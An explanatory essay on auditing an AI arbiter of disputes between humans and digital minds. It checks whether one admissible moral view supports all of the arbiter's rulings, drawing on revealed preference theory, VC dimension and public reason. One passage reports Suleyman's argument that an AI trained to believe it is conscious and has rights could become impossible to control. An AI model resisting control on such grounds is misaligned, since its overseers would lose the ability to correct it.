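# Auditing an AI arbiter's consistency relative to a set of admissible moral views

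## What the audit tests and why it leaves correctness aside

An AI arbiter is an AI system that decides between the competing claims of humans and digital minds. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and may have interests that count morally. A faithful emulation of a human brain would be one, and a conscious AI program might be too. Humans and digital minds could come into conflict over anything scarce that both need. Electricity, for example, heats houses and also powers the computers that run digital minds. Computing time, public money and votes could lead to similar disputes.

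In the simplest dispute, one human claimant and one digital claimant want the same resource. The arbiter looks at the facts and issues a ruling that awards the resource to one side. A record is a set of rulings, each with a description of its case. An audit is a check of that record by an outside person or body, called the auditor.

The consistency audit tests whether at least one reasonable moral view supports all the rulings in the record. A moral view here is a rule or a way of scoring outcomes that settles which party should win in each case. This test is weaker than checking each ruling against the correct answer, which would require agreed answers. Disputes between humans and digital minds have no agreed answers because reasonable people disagree about what humans owe to digital minds.

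### How far AI arbitration has come

No arbiter of digital minds' claims exists yet, and arbitration between people and companies has only begun to use AI. On November 3, 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a leading US provider of private dispute resolution, opened its "AI Arbitrator" to two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The National Law Review reports that claims are limited to $25,000. Both parties must agree to use the system. It summarises their submissions, analyses the main issues and drafts an award, but a human arbitrator always decides the case, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. As of March 2026, the system had not yet issued an award, the law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

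Lawmakers and courts are wary of going further. In the fall of 2026, California's governor signed a bill that forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI, as Carolino reports in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (2026). Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award because of overreliance on AI. An AI that issues its own binding rulings on claims by parties whose moral standing is in dispute is at least two steps beyond present practice.

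### Why digital minds' claims are hard to weigh

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) start from the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a "utility monster", a creature that gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. Utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, seems to demand that everyone else give up everything to the monster. Digital minds could make this a practical problem. Shulman and Bostrom replace Nozick's rather insulting name with "super-beneficiary", meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They distinguish this from a "super-patient", a being with superhuman moral status, whose interests would count for more than a human's even if they were no stronger.

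They list nine routes by which digital minds could gain outsized claims, one of which is copying. People can copy software quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does over centuries. An owner could also easily delete an old mind and start a newer edition at once, which might lead to very large numbers of mature minds that die young. If dying young is a serious loss for someone who could have lived long, each of those minds has a strong claim to resources that would extend its life.

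Digital minds may also need few resources to sustain. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of an energy budget that could sustain one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life. A mind on fast enough hardware could also live through thousands of subjective years in a calendar year, so a single digital mind could benefit from far more computing than any human could use to live longer.

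The remaining routes concern how good the lives are. Humans evolved to feel limited pleasure and to grow bored with it, and designers could leave those limits out. They might even build minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst pains. There was little selection pressure for such pleasures, since an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few moments in a fire and cannot gain as much from any single meal. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a designer could make a mind with very strong desires, or one with desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as the desire that at least fourteen stars exist. If it consists in goods like knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds might attain more of them than people can. Minds can also come in any size, and it would be something of a coincidence if the human size yielded the most well-being per unit of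 resource.

Some of this is open to doubt. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post for the research group Arb Research, points out that a large digital population could produce a great deal of well-being without producing it efficiently. An arbiter would have to separate total well-being from efficiency, since the existence of a million other digital minds does not by itself strengthen one mind's claim. The post also finds little argument for the assumption that digital minds will be cheaper to sustain, and it questions whether one mind's greatest pleasure can exceed another's at all. Shulman and Bostrom grant that strength of desire has no ready-made common scale, because standard utility theory defines it only relative to the same agent's other desires. An arbiter that tried to award resources by well-being would have to estimate quantities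 that nobody knows how to compare.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that this difficulty arises to some degree on most reasonable moral views, not just utilitarianism, because humans can lose out without anyone violating their rights. If digital minds have stronger claims to state aid or natural resources, less remains for humans. Their main example is a universal basic income. If every mind gets the same stipend and digital minds multiply fast, the stipend has to fall below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead allocates the money by how much benefit it buys, the money goes to minds with low living costs, because the amount that keeps a human alive for a day could keep a digital mind alive for a year. Voting raises the same problem, since democratic principles would give a digital supermajority control over taxes and property law.

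*Questions about and Objections* disputes the first half of the dilemma. Many welfare states pay disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people call this unfair discrimination. By the same reasoning, a state could pay humans more because they need more. This is a good objection to the claim that fairness requires equal stipends. It also leaves three ways to read "treat both sides equally" (equal money, money where it does most good, or money according to need), and an arbiter could rule differently depending on which it follows.

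### Why there is no answer key

Take the energy example as a case before an arbiter. There is one block of electricity, a human who could live on it for a month, and ten digital minds that could live on it for a year. Assume also that each digital mind has the same moral status as the human. Moral theories still part ways:

- Total utilitarianism favours the ten digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom state its simplest implication bluntly: humans should hand over all resources to super-beneficiaries and perish once they are no longer useful.
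- Deontological theories, which put duties and rights before totals, tend to ask first who owns the electricity. Many of them treat giving away one's own property as more than duty requires, and taking someone else's to redistribute it as wrong. On these theories a human who has paid for the block keeps it.
- Some contractarian theories, which derive fair shares from a bargain between the parties, favour the human for as long as humans hold more power.
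- Views that allow a community to put its own members first may also favour the human. But a digital mind that works as an administrator or a personal assistant may have closer ties to the community than a human stranger on the other side of the globe.

Each of these answers has a drawback. The utilitarian one could be fatal to humanity, and the contractarian one offers little to anyone too weak to bargain. Anyone who defends a special privilege for humans has to explain how it differs from the discredited doctrines once used to justify oppressing other groups, a comparison that Shulman and Bostrom make.

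They offer some common ground, such as a proposed principle of non-discrimination, which holds that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on. *Questions about and Objections* notes that someone who thinks only biological neurons can produce consciousness can accept this principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests. The principle also gives little guidance on minds unlike any human's. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who could duplicate themselves at will would probably face new rules, perhaps one that made them share their voting power with their copies. Similar rules might then be fair for digital minds, but someone would still have to work out which ones.

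The other proposal is a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all future resources and humans 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a total utilitarian would find this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, and that ordinary humans might find it over 90% as good as keeping everything, because the digital economy would be so rich. The second figure presumably assumes that extra wealth benefits a person less the more they have, though they don't say so. Even if both figures are right, an arbiter couldn't decide who should get a particular block of electricity this month from a split of the total. It would need a further rule for individual cases, and the theories that conflicted over the total would also conflict over that rule.

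The people who build AI disagree too. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing the values it wants its AI model, Claude, to have. The document states that Anthropic is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests matter in their own right, and calls questions about Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain". In October the company banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models (Shanklin, 2026).

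Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, rejects all of this. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) quotes the constitution's remarks on moral status to attack them, and writes that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer". He also argues that a system might be impossible to control if it has learned in training to believe it may be conscious and have rights. He still disagreed in a podcast interview around the start of December, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*.

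This disagreement is partly about a factual question, whether there is anything it is like to be Claude, and partly about what to do while the facts are unclear. The second question involves moral uncertainty, which means being unsure which moral theory is correct. Better evidence about consciousness would help with the first question but leave much of the second unresolved. Under an answer key based on Suleyman's view, the human would win every dispute with a present-day AI, because he thinks the AI has no interests to weigh. Many answers would be blank in a key based on Anthropic's constitution. The arbiter's grade would therefore depend mostly on which key the auditor chose.

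### What the auditor asks instead

The auditor lists the moral views that a reasonable person could hold, called the admissible set, and checks whether any one of them could have produced every ruling in the record. If one could, the arbiter has at least behaved like someone with a defensible position. If none could, the arbiter fails, even if each ruling looks sensible by itself. The auditor does not judge who should have won any case, so people with opposed moral convictions can all use the test. This also means that an arbiter can pass and still be wrong in case after case, because the view that fits its rulings may be mistaken.

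Suppose the admissible set holds just two views. Under the benefit view, a resource should go to the side that would gain more total well-being from it, while under the entitlement view it should go to the side that already has a valid contract for it.

In the first case, a retired man has a contract for a block of electricity that will heat his house for a month. Ten digital minds have no contract, but the same electricity would keep them alive for a year, and they would gain much more in total than he would. The arbiter rules for the man. In the second case, a digital mind has a contract for an hour on a large computer and plans to use it for a game. A human patient needs the same hour so surgeons can plan a difficult operation, and would gain far more from it. The arbiter rules for the patient.

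Each ruling is easy to defend on its own, but the record fails because neither view supports both. The entitlement view supports the first ruling, but under that view the computer in the second case would have stayed with the digital mind that had the contract. The benefit view supports the second ruling, but under it the electricity in the first case would have gone to the ten digital minds.

The arbiter could have passed by ruling for the ten digital minds and then for the patient, as the benefit view requires, or for the man and then for the digital mind, as the entitlement view requires. The auditor would accept either record, even though the two contain opposite rulings in both cases. The result also depends on which views the auditor admits. Adding a third view, on which human needs come before digital ones, would let the original record pass, because that view supports both the man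 and the patient. An auditor who reports a failure therefore has to publish the list of admitted views with it.

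## The joint consistency test, step by step

The arbiter ruled for the retired man and then for the surgical patient. Some admissible view supports each ruling, but no single admissible view supports both. The arbiter therefore passes the case-by-case test, which requires only that each ruling in the record have the support of some admissible view, possibly a different one each time. It fails the joint test, which requires a single admissible view to support every ruling in the record.

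### The two tests in notation

Write V for the admissible set and number the cases from 1 to n. Let rᵢ be the side that won case i, either H for the human or D for the digital mind. Let v(i) be the side that should win case i under the view v. A view supports a ruling when v(i) = rᵢ. Then:

- **Case-by-case test:** for every case i, there is a view v in V such that v(i) = rᵢ.
- **Joint test:** there is a view v in V such that, for every case i, v(i) = rᵢ.

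The case-by-case and joint tests differ only in the order of the quantifiers "for every case" and "there is a view". In the case-by-case test, the auditor can find a different view to fit each case, but in the joint test the auditor has to choose one view first and keep it for every case. Similarly, every guest may like some dish without there being one dish that every guest likes. Any record that passes the joint test also passes the case-by-case test, but many records pass only the case-by-case test.

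When V is a short list, an auditor could run both tests as follows:

1. Publish the list of views before reading any rulings.
2. For each case, establish the facts that the views depend on, such as which side would gain more.
3. Work out who should win under each view and enter the answers in a grid, with a row for each case and a column for each view.
4. Mark every cell that matches the arbiter's ruling.
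5. Pass the record on the case-by-case test if every row has at least one mark. Pass it on the joint test if at least one column has marks all the way down.

Three views and 20 cases require only 60 comparisons. A failure on the joint test is also easy to demonstrate, because the auditor needs only one conflicting ruling for each view. With three views, three rulings are always enough, and sometimes two will do.

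### Six cases and three views

Let the admissible set contain these views:

- **W (welfare):** the resource goes to the side that would gain more well-being from it.
- **N (need):** the resource goes to the side that is worse off before the ruling.
- **E (entitlement):** the resource goes to the side that already held it.

Six disputes reach the arbiter, each between one human and one digital mind. We assume, generously, that someone has managed to measure both sides' gains on a common scale.

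| Case | Resource | Human's gain | Digital mind's gain | Worse off | Prior holder | W | N | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Electricity | 2 | 10 | Human | Human | D | H | H |
| 2 | Electricity | 10 | 2 | Digital | Digital | H | D | D |
| 3 | Computing time | 3 | 6 | Digital | Human | D | D | H |
| 4 | Computing time | 6 | 3 | Human | Digital | H | H | D |
| 5 | Public grant | 4 | 5 | Human | Digital | D | H | D |
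| 6 | Public grant | 5 | 4 | Digital | Human | H | D | H |

Cases 1 and 2, cases 3 and 4, and cases 5 and 6 are mirror pairs. The two cases in each pair are alike except that the human and the digital party have swapped places. Whether a party is human or digital makes no difference under any of the three views, so under each view the human wins exactly one case in every pair.

An arbiter that rules for the human in all six cases passes the case-by-case test, because each ruling has the support of at least one admissible view. N and E support the ruling in case 1, W in case 2, E in case 3, W and N in case 4, N in case 5, and W and E in case 6.

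The same record fails the joint test after two rulings. Case 1 rules out W, because the digital mind would have gained five times as much from the electricity. Case 2 rules out both N and E, because the digital mind was worse off and already held the electricity. Either of the other two mirror pairs would also have been enough on its own. Over the whole record, each view agrees with the arbiter in three cases, one from each pair: W in cases 2, 4 and 6, N in cases 1, 4 and 5, and E in cases 1, 3 and 6.

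The weakness of the case-by-case test has a close parallel in economics. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) studies a person who picks one option from each of many menus and may rank the options differently for different menus. Any pattern of choices can then be explained by giving each menu its own ranking. The paper proposes finding the smallest number of rankings that explains all the choices, and an auditor could count moral views the same way.

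A ruling that no admissible view supports fails even the case-by-case test. This can't happen in a contested case, where admissible views disagree, because there are only two possible winners and each has at least one view in its favour. All six cases in the table are contested, so all 2⁶ = 64 possible records pass the case-by-case test. Only three pass the joint test: DHDHDH, HDDHHD and HDHDDH, which are the columns for W, N and E.

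### Views with adjustable weights

Many moral views don't include exact numbers. A prioritarian, for example, thinks a gain matters more when it goes to the worse-off side, but may be unsure how much more. Suppose this person multiplies the worse-off side's gain by k, where k is at least 1. Setting k = 1 gives view W. If k is large enough, the worse-off side always wins, as under N. Infinitely many values lie in between, so the auditor can't give each one a column in the grid.

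Treating each ruling as a limit on k avoids this problem. In case 1, the human is worse off and would gain 2, while the digital mind would gain 10. A ruling for the human therefore requires 2k > 10, or k > 5. In case 5, the human is again worse off and would gain 4, while the digital mind would gain 5, so a ruling for the human requires 4k > 5, or k > 1.25.

Suppose the arbiter rules for the digital mind in case 1 and for the human in case 5. Any k between 1.25 and 5 supports both rulings, so the record passes so far. If the arbiter rules the opposite way in both cases, k would have to be above 5 and below 1.25. No k can be both, so the record fails. Cases 3 and 4 put no limit on k, because the worse-off side also gains more and should win whatever k is.

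Setting aside exact ties, the infinitely many values of k produce three records across the six cases. Two are the records of W and N. The third, DHDHHD, comes from any k between 1.25 and 5 and would have failed against the original list of three views. The arbiter that always rules for the human fails here too, because no k supports its ruling in case 3.

The method extends to views with several weights. Suppose a view scores each side by a weighted sum of considerations such as welfare, need and prior holding. For case i, let xᵢ list the digital mind's figure minus the human's on each consideration, and let w list the weights. The digital mind should win if w·xᵢ is positive, and the human should win if it is negative. Each ruling therefore gives an inequality in w, and a record passes the joint test if some set of weights satisfies all the inequalities at once. Linear programming, a standard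 method for such systems, can check this quickly even for long records. Mixtures, which give fixed weights to whole moral theories, lead to inequalities of the same kind.

### What economists test: Afriat's theorem

Economists have long studied an even more permissive version of this problem. In revealed preference theory, they infer people's preferences from their choices, and the basic test is whether any utility function at all could explain a set of purchases. A utility function gives each bundle of goods a score, and it explains the purchases if each bundle the shopper bought had the highest score among those that cost no more than it did.

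Some sets of purchases fail the test. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives a numerical example, retold here with bread and milk. On Monday bread costs 2 and milk costs 1, and a shopper buys 4 of each for 12. On Tuesday bread costs 1 and milk costs 2, and the shopper buys 2 bread and 5 milk, also for 12. Tuesday's bundle would have cost only 9 on Monday, but the shopper passed it up, which suggests that Monday's bundle is better. Monday's bundle would have cost exactly 12 on Tuesday, and the shopper passed that up too, so Tuesday's bundle must be at least as good as Monday's. No utility function can satisfy both conditions if more of everything is better.

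The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such cycles of any length. A bundle is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. Purchases violate GARP if they contain a chain in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. In the example, Tuesday's bundle is revealed preferred to Monday's, and Monday's is strictly revealed preferred to Tuesday's, so the two bundles form a cycle that violates GARP.

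It is easy to see that a utility maximizer never produces such a cycle, since some bundle would have to score higher than itself. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the much less obvious converse. The survey by Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, states the theorem for a finite set of purchases as an equivalence between several conditions, including these:

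- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There is a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase t such that, for every pair of purchases s and t, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ). Here xₜ is the bundle bought at prices pₜ.
- A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains all the purchases.

The test is practical because linear programming can solve the inequalities in the middle condition. With Monday as 1 and Tuesday as 2, Tuesday's bundle cost 3 less than Monday's at Monday's prices, so u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁. The two bundles cost the same at Tuesday's prices, so u₁ ≤ u₂. Since λ₁ is positive, these inequalities can't both hold. When the inequalities do have a solution, its numbers define a utility function. Each purchase t gives a formula, uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ), and the utility of any bundle x is the lowest value among these formulas.

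An auditor can borrow much of this, but three differences matter. First, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a utility function that gives every bundle the same score would explain any purchases. Economists therefore assume that more is better. The moral equivalent is a view on which both sides always have equally good claims. If ties counted as support, every record would pass under such a view, so the auditor needs views on which one side has the better claim.

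GARP also finds contradictions only when the same options turn up in more than one choice. Basu and Echenique (2020) observe in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* that if an experimenter asks about pairs of options and never repeats an option, any set of answers will fit some consistent ranking. Disputes are often like this. A particular human and a particular digital mind may contest a particular block of electricity only once. If the auditor admitted every ranking of outcomes, no record of one-off disputes could fail. The joint test can find inconsistency in such a record because the admissible set ties the verdict in one case to the verdict in another through features that the cases share.

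The third difference is that GARP can be too strict when goods come in whole units. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, a consumer buys one unit of a good for 3 while another good costs 2. When the prices swap, the consumer switches and again pays 3. This violates GARP, but a consumer who likes both goods equally and has nothing else to spend money on could behave this way and still maximize utility. An arbiter that awards an indivisible resource also works in whole units, so it is safer for the auditor to check rulings directly against moral views than to treat them as purchases.

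### Near misses and noise

The joint test as stated is harsh. An arbiter that followed W in 199 cases and misread the facts of one would fail, just like an arbiter that ruled by coin flip. Economists have the same problem when they test whether shoppers choose consistently, and one remedy is the Houtman–Maks index, introduced in 1985. *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability* (He and Hu, 2026) describes a version of it as the largest fraction of the observations that a single utility function can explain. For an arbiter, the auditor counts how many rulings each admissible view supports and reports the share for the best-fitting view. The arbiter that always rules for the human scores 3 out of 6.

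Whether a given score is good depends on what chance would produce. With only 64 possible records, it is possible to list them all:

| Rulings supported by the best-fitting view | Number of records | Share of all records scoring at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 18 | 33% |
| 4 | 28 | 77% |
| 3 | 14 | 98% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% |

A score of 5 out of 6 is weak evidence of consistency, because a third of coin-flipping arbiters would do at least as well. The arbiter that always favours the human scores worse than most coin-flippers. Only the record DHHDHD scores lower than that arbiter, because it goes against two of the three views in every case. Yet it rules for each side three times and passes the case-by-case test.

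For longer records, the auditor can compare the arbiter's record with randomly generated ones. Seror (2025) did this with language models' answers to moral survey questions in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*. For each model, he generated 1,000 artificial records by picking at random from the options the model had faced, and counted how many scored at least as well on consistency as the real record. If 3.2% do, the auditor can reject the hypothesis of random answering at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Seror avoided a strict pass or fail because each model saw only 100 randomly drawn options per round, so even a perfectly consistent model might not have found its preferred answer among them.

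Six cases are too few by this standard, because only a perfect record beats 95% of coin-flippers and no record can beat 99%. A longer record can include some exceptions and still pass. With three views and 20 contested cases, at most 1.8% of all possible records agree with at least one view in 16 or more cases, so an arbiter with such a record would beat more than 98% of coin-flippers.

Experiments on human choices show the same pattern. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), 9.1% of random choosers pass one small consistency test with no errors allowed, 25.6% pass with one error allowed and 40.5% with two. One of the full tests uses many more choices, and about one in ten million random choosers pass it with no errors allowed and fewer than one in 100,000 with two.

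One drawback of the Houtman–Maks index is that it counts every exception equally. Ruling against W in case 5, where the gains are 5 and 4, affects an arbiter's score as much as ruling against it in case 1, where they are 10 and 2. The index also doesn't depend on which side the exceptions favour, so an arbiter that follows W except when a human would lose something valuable could still score well if such cases are rare.

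An auditor could instead weigh exceptions by their size. Afriat proposed such an index for shoppers, based on the fraction of their budget that they misspend. Chen and colleagues prove that no index for shopping data can be both accurate and continuous. An index is accurate if it gives a perfect score to exactly those datasets that some well-behaved utility function explains, and continuous if tiny changes in the data never make the score jump. The bread and milk example shows why. If the shopper had bought very slightly less bread and more milk on Monday, still for 12, that bundle would have cost just over 12 on Tuesday and the contradiction would have vanished. The Houtman–Maks index is accurate and jumps at this point. Afriat's index is continuous and gives the original purchases a perfect score, although they violate GARP.

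Computing time can also be an obstacle. With a short list of views, finding the best fit takes a simple count. With an infinite family of views, finding the largest consistent part of a record can be much harder than checking whether the whole record is consistent. He and Hu show this for surveys in which a respondent has an unknown ideal answer and faces different constraints in each round. The ideal could lie in either of two directions from each answer, which suggests up to 2ⁿ patterns to check over n rounds, but they prove that at most 2(m+1)n of these matter for a survey with m questions. For five questions and 160 rounds that is 1,920, few enough for a computer to check one by one. But computing the Houtman–Maks index, which measures the largest consistent part, is NP-hard for the same surveys, so no known method stays fast as records grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one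 exists.

### How demanding the test is

Beatty and Crawford (2011) warn in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?* that when data pass a consistency test, the result may be a success for the theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". Two measures help to distinguish these cases.

In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by generating random choices and reporting the share that fail. Reinhard Selten's 1991 measure of predictive success instead uses the area, which is the share of all possible behaviour that the theory allows, and subtracts it from the observed pass rate. In the six-case example, the case-by-case test has a power of 0 and an area of 1. If every arbiter passed it, its predictive success would be 1 − 1 = 0. The joint test has a power of 61/64, or about 95%, and an area of 3/64. If every arbiter passed it, its predictive success would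 be about 0.95.

These figures assume that a careless arbiter flips a fair coin for each case, and other kinds of careless arbiter are harder to catch. An arbiter that decides at random but always gives each side three wins has 20 possible records, and three of them (15%) pass the joint test. An arbiter that flips a coin once for each mirror pair, and reverses its ruling when the parties change places, has only eight possible records, and three of them (37.5%) pass. An auditor should therefore consider which kind of arbitrariness to rule out. Economists have also refined their random benchmarks. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the use of random choosers to Gary Becker in 1962 and notes a later, more realistic benchmark that draws from the choices people actually made.

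A test can also rule out less behaviour as the choices become more complicated. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, start with two budgets and two goods, where about 82% of all possible behaviour satisfies GARP. Adding a third good raises this to about 95%. They prove that, under mild conditions on prices, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows and the number of observations stays fixed.

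This is because a violation requires a cycle, and every cycle includes at least one purchase heavily skewed towards goods that were relatively cheap on another occasion in the cycle, as Tuesday's milk was on Monday. With many goods, random spending is nearly always spread too evenly for that, just as a hundred coin flips almost never come up nearly all heads. Rich case descriptions carry a similar risk for an auditor, because the more features a view may weigh freely, the easier it is to find weights that fit whatever the arbiter did.

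### Counting what a flexible family can fit

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility. A family of views shatters a group of cases if every possible set of rulings on those cases matches some view in the family. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the family can shatter. If the family shatters the cases in a record, the arbiter will pass the test however it rules on them.

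Basu and Echenique explain the idea with a story about a theorist and a journal editor. The theorist can't tamper with a subject's answers but can choose the questions. The editor suspects that the theorist chose questions on which her theory could explain any answers. Once the number of questions exceeds the theory's VC dimension, the editor knows that some answers would have refuted the theory. A developer that supplies the cases for its arbiter's audit is in much the same position as the theorist.

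The VC dimension of a finite list of views is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of views, a bound given in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The list of W, N and E therefore has dimension 1. The prioritarian family contains infinitely many views but also has dimension 1, because the verdict in each case can change at most once as k rises from 1. If views add up three weighted considerations and differ only in the weights, the dimension is at most 3.

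The Sauer–Shelah lemma turns the VC dimension into a limit on how many records can pass. Chang and Fang (2025), in *VC-Dimension vs Degree*, state and prove it in this form: a family with VC dimension d can produce at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

different patterns on n cases, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. One way to see why is to start from another counting result, which says that any collection of patterns shatters at least as many groups of cases as it has patterns, if the empty group counts as one. A family with VC dimension d shatters no group larger than d. The sum above is the number of groups of size d or less, so the family cannot have more patterns than that.

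With d = 3 and 20 cases, the bound is 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 records. There are 1,048,576 possible records, so a coin-flipping arbiter would pass at most about once in 776 attempts. The table gives the largest number of records that can pass for different dimensions:

| Cases | Possible records | d = 1 | d = 3 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 7 (11%) | 42 (66%) | 64 (100%) |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 (1.1%) | 176 (17%) | 848 (83%) |
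| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 (0.002%) | 1,351 (0.13%) | 60,460 (5.8%) |

These are upper limits. On the six cases above, the prioritarian family produces only three records, although the limit is seven. The table is most useful for deciding how many cases to collect. Ten contested cases are plenty for a family with one adjustable weight, but they provide very little evidence about a family with six.

Some families are so flexible that collecting more cases hardly helps. Basu and Echenique compare theories of how people choose when they don't know which of several states of the world is real. In expected utility theory, a person assigns a probability to each state and maximizes the average payoff. The theory's VC dimension grows in proportion to the number of states, and with ten states, 11 choices can be enough to refute it. Choquet expected utility, which relaxes the rule that probabilities must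 add up, needs more than 250 choices for ten states and more than 180,000 for 20.

In the max–min theory, a person considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution that makes it look worst. With three or more states, the VC dimension of this theory is infinite. A theorist who picks the questions can therefore write a questionnaire of any length that could not refute the theory, whatever the answers. Basu and Echenique suggest either restricting the theory's parameters or knowing precisely how the choices came about. An auditor who wants to admit a very flexible moral view can likewise limit the weights it may use or prevent the developer from choosing the cases.

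## Which moral views are admitted

Adding one view to the list can turn a failure into a pass. The arbiter that ruled for the human in all six cases failed against W, N and E because each of those views supported only three of its rulings. Under a fourth view, "humans first", the human wins every dispute, and its column in the grid is HHHHHH. This view supports all six rulings, so adding it makes the arbiter pass with no change in its behaviour.

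The change lowers the test's power, a usual measure of its strength, only from about 95% to about 94%, because power depends on how many records fail, not which ones. But the extra record that passes is the most pro-human one possible, one of the two an auditor would most want to catch. Any other record could pass in the same way if the auditor admitted a view with a matching column, so the choice of views needs at least as much defence as the test does.

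Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to tell reasonable views from unreasonable ones, mostly for other purposes.

### Tests of content

The auditor could look only at the view itself and ask whether it is coherent, universalizable and open to argument. A coherent view never awards the same resource to both sides. A universalizable view gives the same verdict in all cases with the same general features, whoever the parties are. A view is open to argument if its supporters would revise it if given a good reason.

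The auditor can apply these tests before reading any rulings, and an unpopular view has the same chance of being admitted as a popular one. Universalizability is also useful because it excludes views such as one on which a particular company's digital minds always win.

The formal tests of coherence, universalizability and openness to argument admit far too many views. "Humans first" is coherent, and it is universalizable as long as its supporters accept that they would lose if they were digital. "Digital minds first" does equally well, and so does a rule that favours whichever party filed its claim earlier in the day. Openness to argument is a trait of people, so to apply that test the auditor would have to judge a view's supporters. Even the view that we should make animals suffer as much as possible can be coherent. To exclude it, the auditor needs a moral minimum that the formal tests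 don't supply.

### Public justification

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, public reason liberals think a state may coerce people only if it can justify the coercion to them by their own standards, or with reasons they could recognise as valid. An arbiter that takes electricity from one party and gives it to another also has the power to coerce, so this standard is a natural one to apply to it.

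In the best-known standard based on reasonable acceptance, John Rawls held that political power is proper only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably endorse, in the light of principles "acceptable to their common human reason". Estlund (1998) quotes this passage in *The Insularity of the Reasonable* and explains that a doctrine can meet the standard without being true. Reasonable people, roughly, are willing and able to reason sincerely with others and accept that honest people will still disagree about religion and ethics. An auditor could admit the moral views that such people hold.

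The main attraction of this approach is that the auditor does not have to claim special moral knowledge. Such knowledge would not give the auditor the right to decide anyway. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that a person who knows better than others what should be done should therefore be in charge.

If every reasonable view had to support a ruling, no ruling in a contested case would be acceptable. The philosopher Gerald Gaus used a looser standard. A rule belongs to his "eligible set" if every reasonable person would rather live under it than have no common rule at all. People can then accept a rule they think is second best.

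The result depends heavily on what would happen without a rule. A supporter of W cares about total well-being, measured here by adding up the winners' gains over the six cases. The total is 42 units under W, 30 under humans first, 24 under N and 20 under E. If the disputed resources would otherwise go to waste, the supporter of W prefers any of these rules to none. If the parties would otherwise flip a coin for each resource, the expected total is 30, so this person would reject both N and E and be indifferent between humans first and the coin flips. Lister (2010), in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*, argues more generally that public justification needs a default for when people don't all agree, and that reasonable people will probably disagree about the default too. Lister (2011) concludes that they will also disagree about which laws are in the eligible set, and that public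 justification therefore can't serve as a threshold. An auditor needs a threshold because each view must be either admitted or excluded.

Which views are admitted also depends on who counts as reasonable. Estlund imagines a standard that allows a doctrine to be used in political justification only if all redheads can accept it. Many redheads would reject that standard, so it fails its own test. To avoid this, a standard has to be "insular", meaning that everyone it treats as qualified agrees that all members of that group, and no one else, are qualified.

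Lister argues that this is very hard to achieve. Suppose that moral views lie on a line from 1 (strongly pro-human) to 7 (strongly pro-digital), and that supporters of each view think any view within two steps of their own is reasonable. If the list contains views 3, 4 and 5, their supporters all accept one another's views. But supporters of view 3 also accept views 1 and 2, and supporters of view 5 also accept views 6 and 7, so both groups will complain about omissions. Widening the list to all seven doesn't help, because supporters of view 1 reject views 4 to 7.

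One reply, which Lister attributes to Estlund, is to treat people as qualified only if they accept the correct standard of qualification. Lister points out that such people accept the standard by definition, so the auditor learns very little from their agreement. Estlund also grants that several closed groups could each meet this condition, such as a religious sect whose members might all agree that only fellow believers count. He concludes that political liberals have to assert that their own standard of who counts is true. The auditor can stay neutral between the admitted views, but likewise has to assert that the rule for admitting them is correct.

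### Limits set by evidence

Jonathan Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience* deals with a similar problem. Governments have to make decisions about animals, human fetuses, lab-grown brain tissue and AI even though people disagree about which of them are sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad. Birch proposes that policy can draw on views within a "zone of reasonable disagreement", which excludes baseless speculation, refusal to look at evidence and abhorrent moral views.

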